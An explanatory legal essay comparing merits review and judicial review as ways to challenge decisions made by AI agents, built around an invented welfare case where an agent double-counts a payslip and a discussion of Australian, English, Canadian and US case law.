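# Merits Review and Process Review as Ways to Contest AI Decisions

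## Two ways to review a decision, and one agent's mistake

Merits review and process review are two ways to challenge an official decision. In merits review, a new decision-maker considers the whole case again and may replace the original decision. Process review is narrower. The reviewer, usually a judge, checks whether the original decision-maker acted within the law, followed a fair procedure and gave adequate reasons. A decision that fails this test usually goes back to the same body, which must decide again.

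Legislatures and courts developed both kinds of review for decisions made by human officials. Government agencies have since given some of this work to computers, and lately to AI systems that can change a record or stop a payment before a person looks at the case. Someone who thinks such a system got her case wrong needs to know which kind of review can correct the mistake, and whether the law gives her either.

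### Decisions, tribunals and courts

In the law that governs public bodies, a decision covers more than approving or refusing an application. The *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the statute behind Australia's main review tribunal, defines a decision to include refusing a licence, imposing a condition, making a demand and "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing". Cutting a pension and demanding money back are both decisions under that definition. But a decision is reviewable only if an Act, or a set of rules with the force of law, lets people apply to the tribunal about it.

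A review is a second look at a decision by someone who can do something about it. It often begins with a different officer inside the agency that made the decision, and may then move to a tribunal, which settles disputes less formally than a court, or to a court itself. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, in *What we do*, describes its task as a fresh look at the facts, law and policy behind a decision, together with any new information. It replaced an older tribunal in October 2024 and hears disputes under more than 400 Acts and instruments, including those on visas, tax and welfare payments. In most court disputes between a person and a government body, the judges consider whether the decision was lawful.

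The word "appeal" covers more than one kind of review. Hearsay, a journal for Queensland barristers, distinguishes appeals in which the court considers facts, law and discretion afresh from appeals limited to legal questions. Someone who gets a letter offering a "right of appeal" therefore knows very little about that right until she finds out what the body hearing the appeal has power to decide.

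### The two models

The standard Australian account of merits review comes from the Administrative Review Council's 1999 guidelines, *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* Somebody other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy, and works out what the decision should be. The Council calls this "stepping into the shoes" of the first decision-maker. The reviewer aims to reach the correct or preferable decision. A decision is correct if it is the only one the law allows, and preferable if the law allows several and it is the best of them on the facts.

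Judicial review is the main form of process review. In English law, it is a challenge to the way a public body reached its decision, and the judges do not substitute their own view of the right answer. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* warns that even after a successful challenge, the public body may be able to make the same decision again, as long as it does so lawfully. *Administrative decisions* (2025), the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance for departments that want new legislation, advises that judicial review is not usually an adequate substitute for merits review.

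### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools, for example by changing records or making payments. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for federal bodies, similarly defines an agent as software that takes in information, keeps track of its own state, and selects and executes actions within permissions assigned to it. An agent run is the full sequence of steps on one task, from the instruction to the last action.

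According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, generative AI such as a chatbot may describe what a person should do, whereas "agentic AI can attempt to do it". In the guide's example of scheduling a meeting, a less autonomous system suggests times and a person sends the invitations, while a more autonomous one takes a one-line instruction, books the meeting and tells the user afterwards.

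CSIS, a Washington policy institute, complains in *Lost in Definition* that vendors apply the label "agent" to anything from a simple chat assistant to a system that works unsupervised for long periods. The ability to act is what matters for review, because an agent that misreads a payslip can itself change a person's income, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives bad advice that she may not follow.

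### The benefits case

An invented benefits agency pays 800 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar that a recipient earns above 300. One recipient earns 900 dollars a fortnight from a part-time job. That is 600 over the threshold, so she loses 300 and receives 500. Her earnings and payment have been the same in each of the last six fortnights, and every payment was correct.

The agency uses an AI agent to check earnings and adjust payments. Its run on her file goes like this:

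1. The agent opens the file and finds one payslip, for 900 dollars.
2. It reads the payslip twice and counts two.
3. It records her income for the fortnight as 1,800 dollars.
4. It applies the formula. She now appears to be 1,500 over the threshold, which takes off 750, and the agent cuts her payment from 500 to 50.
5. It carries the 1,800 back over the six past fortnights, finds an apparent overpayment of 450 in each, and raises a debt of 2,700.
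6. It sends her a notice of the new rate and the debt.
7. It passes the debt to a recovery agent, a second AI agent that collects debts for the agency.

The misreading happens at step 2 and the arithmetic after it is correct, so an auditor who checked only the sums in steps 4 and 5 would find nothing wrong. The debt is also unsupported because a payslip for one fortnight is not evidence of what she earned in the six fortnights before it. Nobody asked her about either point before the money stopped.

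Official guidance would have involved a person at some point in this run. The Digital Transformation Agency lists payments and entitlements among the sensitive actions that need human approval first. The Government of Canada asks for a confirmation step whenever an agent changes a record, approves something or spends money, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. It warns that a small mistake can escalate quickly once an agent has tools. In the invented run, one duplicated document led to a wrong income, a wrong payment, a debt and a collection. An approval step might not have caught the mistake, because an official who saw "income 1,800, new rate 50" but not the payslip behind it would probably have approved the change.

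Two of the agent's steps, the new rate and the debt, are decisions that a real Australian tribunal can usually review. The Administrative Review Tribunal lists both kinds in *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia*. An internal reviewer at Centrelink, the country's welfare payments service, has to look at the decision first, and a first review at the tribunal is free. In *Contestability*, the Digital Transformation Agency tells federal bodies to make sure that using AI in a decision does not reduce the review rights that apply to human decisions.

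The recipient's payment is open to merits review even though a formula fixes the amount and leaves no room for judgement. The Administrative Review Council, writing long before AI agents, accepted that merits review serves no purpose where the law attaches a fixed result to a set of facts, but it made an exception where people can disagree about whether the facts occurred. The review then covers only those facts. The recipient accepts the formula, and the only question is whether she earned 900 or 1,800. The only correct result is a payment of 500 and no debt.

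### Outcome and process can fail separately

Philosophers distinguish the justice of a procedure from the justice of its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a coin toss to decide which team kicks off, where only the procedure can be fair because neither team has a claim to kick off. Most official decisions, unlike a coin toss, have a right answer, or at least better and worse ones, so both the procedure and the result can be wrong. A criminal trial that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person, and a lynch mob can seize someone who is guilty.

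The benefits case, with its facts altered a little, fills all four combinations.

| | Fair and lawful process | Unfair or unlawful process |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | She earned 900. The agent counts one payslip and keeps paying 500. Merits review affirms the decision; process review finds no ground to disturb it. | She has two jobs and really earned 1,800. The agent cuts her to 50 without asking her first. Merits review hears her and still arrives at 50; process review can set the cut aside, and the agency can impose it again after hearing her. |
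| Wrong outcome | She earned 900, but her employer's payslip shows 1,800 by mistake. The agency asks her about it, weighs her answer and believes the payslip. Merits review can take new evidence and restore the 500; process review ordinarily leaves the 50 in place. | The original case: the agent counts one payslip twice and cuts the payment before asking her anything. Merits review restores the 500 and cancels the debt; process review can set both decisions aside and send them back. |

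The choice of review matters most when the outcome is wrong but the process was faultless. Suppose the recipient later obtains bank statements showing 900 a fortnight. A merits reviewer can read them and change the result. A judge on process review would normally ask whether the agency acted lawfully on the information it had, which it did.

A welfare dispute shows how firm this line can be. Centrelink told Anne Hanna that she owed 14,905.54 dollars in overpaid age pension because she had not declared her earnings as a nurse. The first level of the tribunal of the day sent the matter back for recalculation, which reduced the debt to 14,822.86 dollars. The second level went through the evidence again and substituted its own decision that she owed that sum. She then appealed to the Federal Court, where she could raise only questions of law. Justice Jackman (2023), in *Hanna v Secretary, Department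 of Social Services*, dismissed the appeal. The court had no jurisdiction over the merits, and there was "no error of law simply in making a wrong finding of fact", a principle that goes back to a 1987 High Court judgment. The judge added that this did not imply any mistake by the tribunal, so the case is not an example of a wrong debt that survived.

The rule has exceptions. In Hong Kong, courts can quash a decision that depends materially on a clear mistake of fact. CLIC's *Error of facts*, a legal guide for the public, cites a 2007 planning case in which a board had found that a piece of land consisted of "wooded slopes and river valley". The evidence showed that this was plainly wrong, so the court sent the matter back to the board. A payslip counted twice looks like the same sort of mistake. The legal scholar Cane, in *Merits Review and Judicial Review*, argues more broadly that lawyers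 overstate the difference between the two models. Even so, a merits reviewer in the Hong Kong case could have made the new decision itself instead of sending the matter back.

Process review may benefit a person even when the original outcome was right. In the two-jobs version, she wins in court, the agency asks for her side of the story, and the payment falls to 50 again. One reason the process may still matter is that nobody knows the outcome is right until she has had her say, and an agency that doesn't ask her will sooner or later fail to ask someone with one job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another reason, that a procedure can be just in itself, so reaching the same result by a different route may still be objectionable. Merits review also gives her a hearing, before the reviewer, but the reviewer then affirms the cut, and that result doesn't require the agency to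 ask the next person first.

In the original case, the decision fails both merits review and process review, so either would help her. A merits reviewer can end the dispute by setting the payment at 500 and the debt at zero. Process review, however, sends her case back to the agency, and if staff hear her out and then run the same agent on the same file, the agent may well count the payslip twice again.

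### When the agent belongs to a company

All of this assumes that a public body made the decision, but many disputes about AI agents will involve companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogues 30 widely used agent products, and businesses already use agents in customer service and compliance. Suppose the same woman has an income-protection policy with a private insurer, whose agent counts her payslip twice and cuts the payout. The Administrative Review Tribunal can review decisions only where legislation provides for it, which it generally does not for private payouts. Judicial review is unlikely to help her either. In the UK, according to the Institute for Government's *Judicial review*, it applies to government bodies, and to certain others only when they perform a public function. She would have to rely on her contract, on consumer and data protection law, or on the insurer's own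 complaints desk. A contractor that checks earnings for a benefits agency may be treated differently, because it is doing the state's work.

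## Merits review: deciding the case again

The recipient whose payment an AI agent cut from 500 dollars to 50 wants someone to look at her payslip and restore the money. Merits review lets her ask for that. In 1971 a committee of two judges, the Solicitor-General and a law professor told the Australian government that courts generally could not review official decisions on their merits, although "this is usually what the aggrieved citizen is seeking". Parliament legislated for a general merits review tribunal four years later. Justice Kirby retold this history in the High Court of Australia's *Shi v Migration Agents Registration Authority* (2008), a leading case on the extent of such a tribunal's powers.

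### What the reviewer may do

A reviewer who stands in the original decision-maker's shoes may use every power and discretion that the law gave to that person. The 2024 Act, in the version that the Federal Register of Legislation published in May 2026, gives the Administrative Review Tribunal this authority. The tribunal can also collect its own evidence by summoning witnesses and documents. The rules of evidence that courts follow do not bind it, so a member can consider a photograph of a payslip without anyone formally proving it. Donnelly (2024) calls this approach *de novo* review, the legal term for a review that starts afresh.

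After considering the case, the tribunal must make one of four orders. It could make any of them in the benefits case, depending on the evidence.

| Order | Effect | When it might happen in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | The original decision stays in force | She really earned 1,800 in the fortnight, so 50 is right |
| Vary | The tribunal changes part of the decision | She earned 900 plus a 200 bonus, so the rate becomes 400 |
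| Set aside and substitute | The tribunal's decision replaces the original | She earned 900, so the rate is 500 and there is no debt |
| Set aside and remit | The agency decides again, following the tribunal's orders or recommendations | The 1,800 is unsupported, but nobody has her pay records yet |

A varied or substituted decision legally counts as the agency's own, so the agency cannot treat it as an outsider's opinion. It normally takes effect from the date of the original decision. *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, a guide by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, matches these provisions with the ones that governed the old tribunal. The wording is close enough that judgments about the old tribunal remain a good guide to the new one.

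The Act also sets objectives for the tribunal, which must be fair, accessible and as quick, cheap and informal as proper consideration of a case allows. It must also promote public trust and improve the quality of government decisions, so its role is wider than helping one applicant. It may limit the issues and evidence it considers to keep cases manageable.

### Correct or preferable

The test for choosing among the four orders comes from *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*, which three judges of the Federal Court of Australia decided on 3 May 1979. A minister had ordered a man deported after a criminal conviction, and the tribunal had upheld the order. Two of the judges, Bowen and Deane, held that the tribunal should ask whether the decision was "the correct or preferable one on the material before the Tribunal", rather than whether it was right on the minister's own file.

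An official can make a sensible decision on the evidence in front of her and still have it overturned on merits review, because the tribunal decides on the evidence in front of it, which may be better.

The reviewer can replace a decision without first finding a mistake in it. In the 2008 case, the regulator argued that the tribunal, like an appeal court, could replace a decision only after showing that it was wrong when made. Justice Kiefel rejected this because Parliament had given the tribunal the powers to decide for itself what the decision should be. She relied on Justice Smithers, the third judge in *Drake*, who had said that the tribunal reviews the decision, not the reasons for it.

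### Evidence from after the decision

Mr Shi was a registered adviser on visa applications. In July 2003 his regulator found 98 breaches of its code of conduct and cancelled his registration. The tribunal suspended the cancellation while it considered the case. In the meantime, another adviser had to supervise him, and he could not work on protection visas, the kind for refugees. By 2005 the tribunal had found 51 breaches, 47 of them in protection visa cases. But there was no evidence of new breaches, and his supervisor thought highly of him. The tribunal decided that he was fit to practise and replaced the cancellation with a caution, again with conditions.

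The lower courts ruled that the tribunal should have judged Mr Shi as he was in July 2003. All five judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed, though Justice Kiefel dissented from the result because of the conditions on the caution. The legal test was whether he "is" a fit and proper person, and the law did not tie that test to a date. A reviewer applying such a test should use current information, whether or not it helps the applicant.

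Some questions, however, must be answered as of a particular date. Justice Kiefel cited an earlier case about a Mrs Freeman, who lost her widow's pension because she was living with a partner. Although she later qualified again, the tribunal was right to consider only her circumstances on the day of the cancellation, and she had to make a new claim.

The benefits case is closer to Mrs Freeman's than to Mr Shi's, because each fortnight's payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. If the recipient loses her job a month after the cut, her later payments should rise, but the disputed payment does not change. The tribunal can, however, use bank statements that she obtains a month after the cut, because they are new evidence of her earnings in the disputed fortnight.

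### Where government policy fits

Sometimes the law gives officials a choice, and they are expected to follow government policy in making it. Suppose the recipient really had been overpaid 2,700 dollars, and the law allowed the agency to waive debts for hardship, but the agency's policy was to waive them only for people in hospital. A reviewer with all the agency's powers could in theory ignore that policy.

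In a deportation case decided before *Drake*, Justice Brennan, the old tribunal's first president, had set out four questions to ask in order. They were whether the power exists on the facts, whether the policy is consistent with the Act, whether there is a reason not to apply the policy, either generally or in this case, and what the best decision is on the facts with the policy in mind. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), an article on welfare review after Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, describes current practice in similar terms. The tribunal reassesses facts, law and discretion, but it applies government policy unless there are strong reasons to depart from it in the individual case. The tribunal would probably refuse a waiver to most people outside hospital, and might grant one to a woman who had stopped work to nurse a dying parent.

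Reviewers do not have to respect an instruction to software as a policy just because an agency wrote it. If the agency had told its agent to apply her latest income to six earlier fortnights, the instruction would fail Justice Brennan's second question, because the law in the example bases each payment on what she earned in that fortnight.

### How other countries do it

Full reconsideration also exists outside Australia, though the reviewer may belong to a different kind of institution. In the United States, a person whose claim for disability benefits fails can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge considers the claim afresh, can hear witnesses and take new evidence, and does not have to defer to the earlier refusals. The judge works for the agency, not a court, but the law protects the judge's independence.

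In Germany, the administration itself reconsiders contested decisions. An objection goes first to the authority that made the decision, which can change it. If it refuses, a higher authority usually decides the objection, examining both whether the decision was lawful and whether any discretion was used sensibly. An objection generally suspends the decision in the meantime. Several German states have abolished the procedure for many kinds of decision, so people there challenge those decisions directly in court.

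Sweden uses both models. In an ordinary administrative appeal, an administrative court can examine the whole case and replace the agency's decision with its own. Legality review applies to many municipal decisions. Any resident can bring a case, even if the decision does not affect them personally, but the court checks only whether the decision was lawful. It can quash the decision but not replace it.

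In the UK, the statute governing each appeal determines how much a tribunal may reconsider. The Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, explains that legislation may confine an appeal to points of law, or may require the tribunal to give some weight to the original decision-maker's judgement, which lawyers call deference. The more deference a law requires, the further the review is from a fresh decision.

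### Complaints, rechecks and reruns

A complaint, unlike merits review, is a request to look into how an organisation treated a person. An ombudsman who agrees with the complaint can criticise the agency and recommend a remedy, but usually cannot change the decision. A speech published by the ACT Law Society (1989) lists the Ombudsman, judicial review and merits review as separate parts of the Australian system, and they remain separate.

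Some internal reviews are merits review and others are not. The authorised review officer, who looks at a welfare case before the tribunal does, can change the result, so this is merits review even though the officer works for the agency. An official who only confirms that 800 less 750 is 50 has not reviewed the merits, because the mistake was in the income figure. Carney describes a step that replaced an earlier reconsideration around 2022 and offers only an "explanation" from a subject-matter expert. People may think they have to complete this step before they can ask for a real review, and give up.

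Running the same agent on the same file again is weaker still. Many AI systems give different answers on different runs, so the second run might count one payslip instead of two. The agency would then have two conflicting counts, and somebody would still have to check the file. If the agent counts two again, the mistake is repeatable. Either way, nobody has asked the recipient anything, and the file contains no new evidence.

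### The benefits case at the tribunal

Suppose the recipient's case follows the Australian route. The authorised review officer sees an income of 1,800 on the screen, checks the sums and confirms both the new rate and the debt. The recipient then asks the tribunal to review both.

The application does not stop the cut or the collection. She asks for a stay, an order that suspends a decision during the review. The tribunal can grant one if that is desirable to make the review effective. Suppose the tribunal suspends the debt but leaves the lower rate in place. The agency must then stop its recovery agent.

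It may also be unclear who answers for the decision, because the Act treats the person who made a decision as the decision-maker, and no person made this one. Other legislation may treat a computer's decision as the agency head's. If nothing else settles who the decision-maker is, the tribunal's President can name the person best able to carry out the decision-maker's duties.

Those duties help her. Within 28 days the agency must give her and the tribunal a statement of reasons and every relevant document it holds, including one payslip for 900 dollars. The agency must also use its best endeavours to help the tribunal reach the correct or preferable decision, so its representative should not defend a figure that is inconsistent with the documents. A sensible official would concede. The agency can no longer change the decision alone once she has applied, but if both sides agree on new terms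 in writing, the tribunal can adopt them without a hearing.

If the agency stands by its decision, the tribunal will probably assign one member. The member asks the recipient about her work and gets her employer's pay records for the disputed fortnight and the six before it. The records show that she earned 900 each fortnight, so the formula gives 500 for each. She received 500 in each of the earlier six, so the overpayment is zero.

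The law allows only one answer on these facts, so the "correct" half of the test applies. The member sets aside both decisions and substitutes a rate of 500 dollars a fortnight and no debt. The new rate normally applies from the date of the old one, so the agency also owes her arrears. If she has been paid 50 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, the arrears are ten times 450, or 4,500 dollars, unless a special welfare rule sets a later starting date. The agency must also return anything the recovery agent collected before the stay.

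### Why the reviewer need not understand the agent

The member never needed to know how the agent worked or why it counted the payslip twice, because the payment depends only on her income and the formula. If a clerk or a faulty spreadsheet had made the same mistake, the same pay records would have led to the same 500 dollars. Justice Smithers's remark that the tribunal reviews the decision, not the reasons for it, long predates AI agents but applies well to them. A company's claim that its model is too complex to explain is no reason to delay a merits review.

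This argument is strongest when there is evidence of the disputed fact outside the system, as there is with wages, and harder to apply when an AI system's output is the agency's main evidence. Suppose an AI agent infers from a recipient's spending that she probably lives with a partner, and the agency cuts her payment on that basis. The reviewer can still look at her lease, hear from her and perhaps from the supposed partner, and decide without the inference. But if the agency insists that the inference deserves weight, the reviewer needs some reason to trust it, such as how often the system is wrong about people like her. This concerns the system's record of accuracy, not its inner workings. If the agency has no answer, the reviewer can give the inference little or no weight.

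She does need to know which fact is in dispute. If the notice says only "your new rate is 50", she has no reason to look for payslips and might spend months arguing about her rent. She can learn which fact matters from the agency's statement of reasons during the review, but by then she has had to apply without knowing what went wrong.

Correcting her payment also leaves the agent unchanged. In the visa adviser's case, Justice Kiefel noted that the tribunal could examine the breaches the regulator had identified but had no general power to investigate others. Similarly, a tribunal hearing one recipient's case can decide what she earned, but it is not set up to find out how many other payslips the agent has counted twice.

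### Objections to merits review

Tribunal members often know less about a subject than the agency whose work they review. In one case, a regulator that deals with visa advisers every day found 98 breaches, and the tribunal reviewing its decision found 51. The difference does not show which was right, but a critic could reasonably ask why a generalist tribunal should make the final decision.

The Act allows for this to some extent. The President can appoint two or three members when a case needs particular expertise. Justice Davies, a later president of the old tribunal, held in 1981 that the tribunal may take account of the original decision, especially where it rested on special knowledge, as long as the tribunal then reaches its own view. The tribunal can also send a matter back if the agency is better equipped to investigate. These answers are more satisfactory for payslips than for aircraft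 safety, where substituting a bad decision could be dangerous. The objection also assumes that a specialist made the first decision. When an agent acted alone and no official looked at the file, there is no expert judgement to respect. Carney worries instead that the new tribunal's higher proportion of legally trained members may lead it to behave like a court and lose its understanding of administration.

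Another objection is that results depend on who hears the case. Two people with the same debt and the same hardship may get different answers from two members, which looks unfair. If the law allows only one answer, at least one of them is wrong, and further review can correct it. Welfare applicants can have a second tribunal review as of right. For harder questions, the Act created a guidance and appeals panel of senior members. Members who are not judges must have regard to the panel's rulings but need not follow them, so some variation will remain wherever the law leaves a choice. Software usually looks more consistent, but an agent that counts every duplicated payslip twice is also consistent, so consistency counts for little until somebody has checked that the common answer is right.

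The objection about democracy is more serious. Unlike ministers, tribunal members do not answer to Parliament and voters, yet they may make a choice that a minister's policy would rule out. *Drake* was such a dispute because the minister had a policy on deporting people with convictions.

The defence is partly constitutional. Parliament gave the tribunal its powers and can narrow them, for instance by binding reviewers to a formula. The tribunal is also part of the executive, not a court overruling it. When it departs from a policy, it does so in one person's case, and the policy stays in force for everyone else. Justice Brennan usually followed ministerial policy partly because doing so keeps decisions consistent.

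However, a tribunal that normally follows policy can do a great deal for someone whose income the agency got wrong, and rather little for someone who objects to the policy itself. She can argue at the tribunal or in court that the policy is unlawful, but if it is lawful and harsh, she will probably have to persuade the minister.

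## Process review: checking how the decision was made

To challenge the cut to her payment in court, the recipient has to show that the agency broke one of the legal rules on how public bodies make decisions, because the court will not normally decide what she earned. Lawyers call these rules grounds of review, and courts in England, Australia and Canada apply broadly similar ones. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has given two lectures on how they apply to automated decisions. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) groups them under three headings: illegality (the body went beyond its legal powers), procedural impropriety (it used an unfair procedure) and irrationality (its decision was outside the reasonable range).

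### The grounds

The table splits those headings into seven narrower grounds and applies each to the original benefits case, where the agent counted one payslip twice.

| Ground | What the agency must do | The benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Have a legal power to make the decision, and leave it to whoever holds that power | An AI agent made the cut, so the agency must show that the law lets it use one |
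| Fair hearing | Tell her the case against her, let her answer, and have no stake in the result | Nobody asked her about the payslip |
| Relevant considerations | Consider what the law requires and ignore what it rules out | The agent ignored her actual earnings in the six earlier fortnights |
| Some evidence | Have evidence for each important finding | One payslip for 900 is no evidence of 1,800 |
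| No blind application of policy | Where the law leaves a choice, be willing to make exceptions | The formula leaves no choice about the rate, but the agency may have a choice about waiving the debt |
| Reasonableness | Reach a result that a reasonable body could reach | The income figure contradicts the only document on the file |
| Reasons | Explain the decision, if a statute or fairness requires it | The notice gives the new rate and the debt, but not the income behind them |

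She needs only one ground, but a court may refuse to act on a mistake that could not have changed the result. The lack of a hearing is probably her easiest argument, because the agency cannot deny that it never asked her anything.

English judges usually decide these cases from written statements, without hearing witnesses or ordering the public body to hand over documents. They rely instead on its duty of candour, which requires it to tell the court the relevant facts even when they damage its case. An agency that knew its agent had counted the payslip twice would have to admit it, but if it had never checked, it might have nothing to admit.

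### Why "process" is an imperfect name

Courts also correct some mistakes of substance. Suppose the agency had interpreted the law as letting it apply one fortnight's income to six others. English and Australian judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so they could rule that interpretation wrong even if the agency had consulted her properly. The court case that ended Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme, also depended on whether averaged income could prove a debt. Irrationality is another exception, because a judge has to look at the result to decide whether it is unreasonable.

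In a few cases, the court decides the facts itself. Some powers exist only if a particular fact is true, and a judge may then hear witnesses and decide whether that fact is true. In a 2009 case, the UK Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves whether a young asylum seeker was a child, because a council's duties depended on the person's age.

The statute's wording can therefore matter a great deal to the recipient. If the agency may recover money "where a person was overpaid", her lawyer can at least argue that a judge should decide whether she was. If the statute instead says "where the agency is satisfied that a person was overpaid", the judge will probably ask only whether the agency had a proper basis for being satisfied.

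### What a court can order

A judge can quash the decision, order the agency to decide again lawfully, forbid it to act (for example, by collecting the debt), or declare what the law is. After quashing a decision, the judge usually remits it, which means sending it back to the agency to be decided again. Judges have discretion over remedies, but according to Sales a court will not refuse one without good reason.

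Since 2015, English legislation has generally required judges to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The woman with two jobs, who really did earn 1,800, might therefore lose her case in England even though nobody heard her before the cut.

English judges can also substitute their own decision, but only for a decision of a court or tribunal that made an error of law, and only if just one answer was possible. The benefits agency is neither a court nor a tribunal, so the judge could not set her payment at 500. A judgment may still leave 500 as the only rate the agency can lawfully choose.

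### The constitutional case for the limit

The best-known Australian defence of this restraint comes from *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin*, a 1990 High Court of Australia case. New South Wales had replaced its magistrates' courts, and the government did not appoint Mr Quin, a magistrate in the old courts, to the new ones. A court found that the government had acted unfairly because it had relied on allegations without giving him and several colleagues a chance to answer them. The government then agreed to reconsider him, but in competition with other candidates. He wanted to be considered on his own merits, as he would have been under the government's earlier policy. The High Court ruled against him by three to two.

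According to Justice Brennan, who wrote the four questions on government policy as the old tribunal's first president, a court declares and enforces the law that sets the boundaries of a power. Doing so may also prevent an injustice, but a court has no general authority to cure unjust or mistaken decisions. The person to whom Parliament gave the power decides the merits, and answers to ministers and voters. He added that judges lack the training to weigh policy, and that a contest between two sides is a poor way to do it. Australia's constitution also separates federal judicial power from administration, which is why a tribunal within the executive conducts merits review there.

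The argument about policy is weaker when the dispute is over a payslip. What somebody earned in a fortnight is an ordinary question of fact, which judges routinely answer in wage claims. The usual reasons for leaving it to the agency are cost, certainty and the first decision-maker's closer knowledge of the case. But an agent that read one document and spoke to nobody knew no more about the case than a judge reading the same document. This objection does not defeat the constitutional argument, which depends on who holds the power and not on how well they use it. Justice Brennan conceded, though, that the merits are off limits to courts only so far as they can be separated from legality.

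### How strict the courts are

English courts have traditionally made irrationality very hard to prove. In the 1947 *Wednesbury* case, a cinema challenged a council's rule against admitting children under fifteen on Sundays. The court upheld the rule and said it would intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Judges examine a decision more closely when it affects human rights, and may then ask whether it was proportionate.

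Canadian courts focus on the decision-maker's reasoning. *Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of foreign governments' representatives, and the Supreme Court of Canada found her reading of the law unreasonable. The judgment requires "an internally coherent and rational chain of analysis" that fits the facts and the law, and the person challenging the decision must show a serious flaw in that reasoning. Canadian judges usually apply the same test to an agency's interpretation of its own statute, so they defer more on questions of law than English or Australian judges do. They reweigh evidence only in exceptional circumstances, but they will intervene over a fundamental error in fact-finding.

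In the United States, federal courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this standard requires an agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The regulator in that case had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. When an agency decides an individual's benefits after a hearing, the court usually asks whether substantial evidence supports the findings.

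On the original facts, the agency would probably lose under all three approaches, since one payslip for 900 dollars cannot support a finding of 1,800 dollars. The choice of approach matters more when the agency explains little. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a recipient who is given only a number may have to prove that no reasonable agency could have reached it. An American or Canadian judge who cannot follow the agency's reasoning may set the decision aside for that reason alone.

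### Whether there was a decision, and whose it was

A case about automation can fail before a court reaches any of these grounds, as *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018) shows. Joseph Pintarich owed about 821,000 dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on the last day. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and waived only a very small part of the interest.

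All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. They said such a decision needs a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive it. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

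Justice Kerr dissented. He would have looked at whether the act was part of the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown its letters by giving evidence about what an officer had been thinking. He doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because people and automated systems now often make decisions together.

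At least on the ordinary understanding, an agent has no mental process of the kind the majority required, so under their test the cut in the benefits case would not be a decision. This might block a claim under a statute that allows review only of "decisions". It would also leave the agency with no legal basis for paying her 50 instead of 500. Courts need not read *Pintarich* that broadly, since it concerned one power to waive interest and a human officer who made a mistake. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asked in response to the case whether the traditional doctrines still fit. Parliament can solve the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own, as it did for the registration of business names.

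The agency also needs the legal power to use a machine. UK law assumes that a minister's officials may exercise the minister's powers, because no minister could read every file. Sales warned against assuming that the same rule covers software. The issue may hardly arise if a person actively makes each decision with an AI system's help. It becomes serious when the system acts alone, or when its supervisor takes no part in individual cases. In an earlier lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) suggested treating "the will of the computer" as "the will of the authority". The agency could then no longer blame its software, but the recipient of a decision could still argue that the agency had no power to use the software. The law firm Torkin Manes considers it unresolved how far a Canadian tribunal may delegate its decisions to AI.

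### Officials who follow the software

Many agencies have a person approve the system's recommendations, but that person may approve them too readily. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe automation bias as trusting computers too much or inappropriately, and so partly giving up one's own judgement. Researchers first noticed it among cockpit crews, and a 2012 review of 74 papers found it in several fields, including healthcare.

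The evidence from government is more mixed. In three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants, people decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a numerical prediction that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow the algorithm, perhaps because a scandal over childcare benefits and a discriminatory algorithm had just broken. However, one of the studies found that people relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. A judge therefore cannot assume that an official trusted software too much just because it was available.

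Kazim and Tomlinson identify several grounds that might apply to automation bias. An official who looks only at the system's recommendation may have ignored relevant considerations. An official who always follows it may have failed to exercise a discretion that the law gave to a person. Relying on unchecked information may breach the duty to make reasonable inquiries. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, no court had applied these grounds to automation bias. They expected the bias to be difficult to prove, since it would show up mainly in patterns across many decisions, and governments do not always collect or publish that data.

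Sometimes the problem is visible in a log. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told the news site Daily Hive that he doubted anybody had reviewed an application because the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as its processing. The immigration department replied that AI makes no final decisions. In the benefits case, an official who approved "income 1,800, new rate 50" without opening the payslip would have a similar problem. Sales suggested that a person's involvement makes a decision lawful if she exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. This official would fail at least the last condition.

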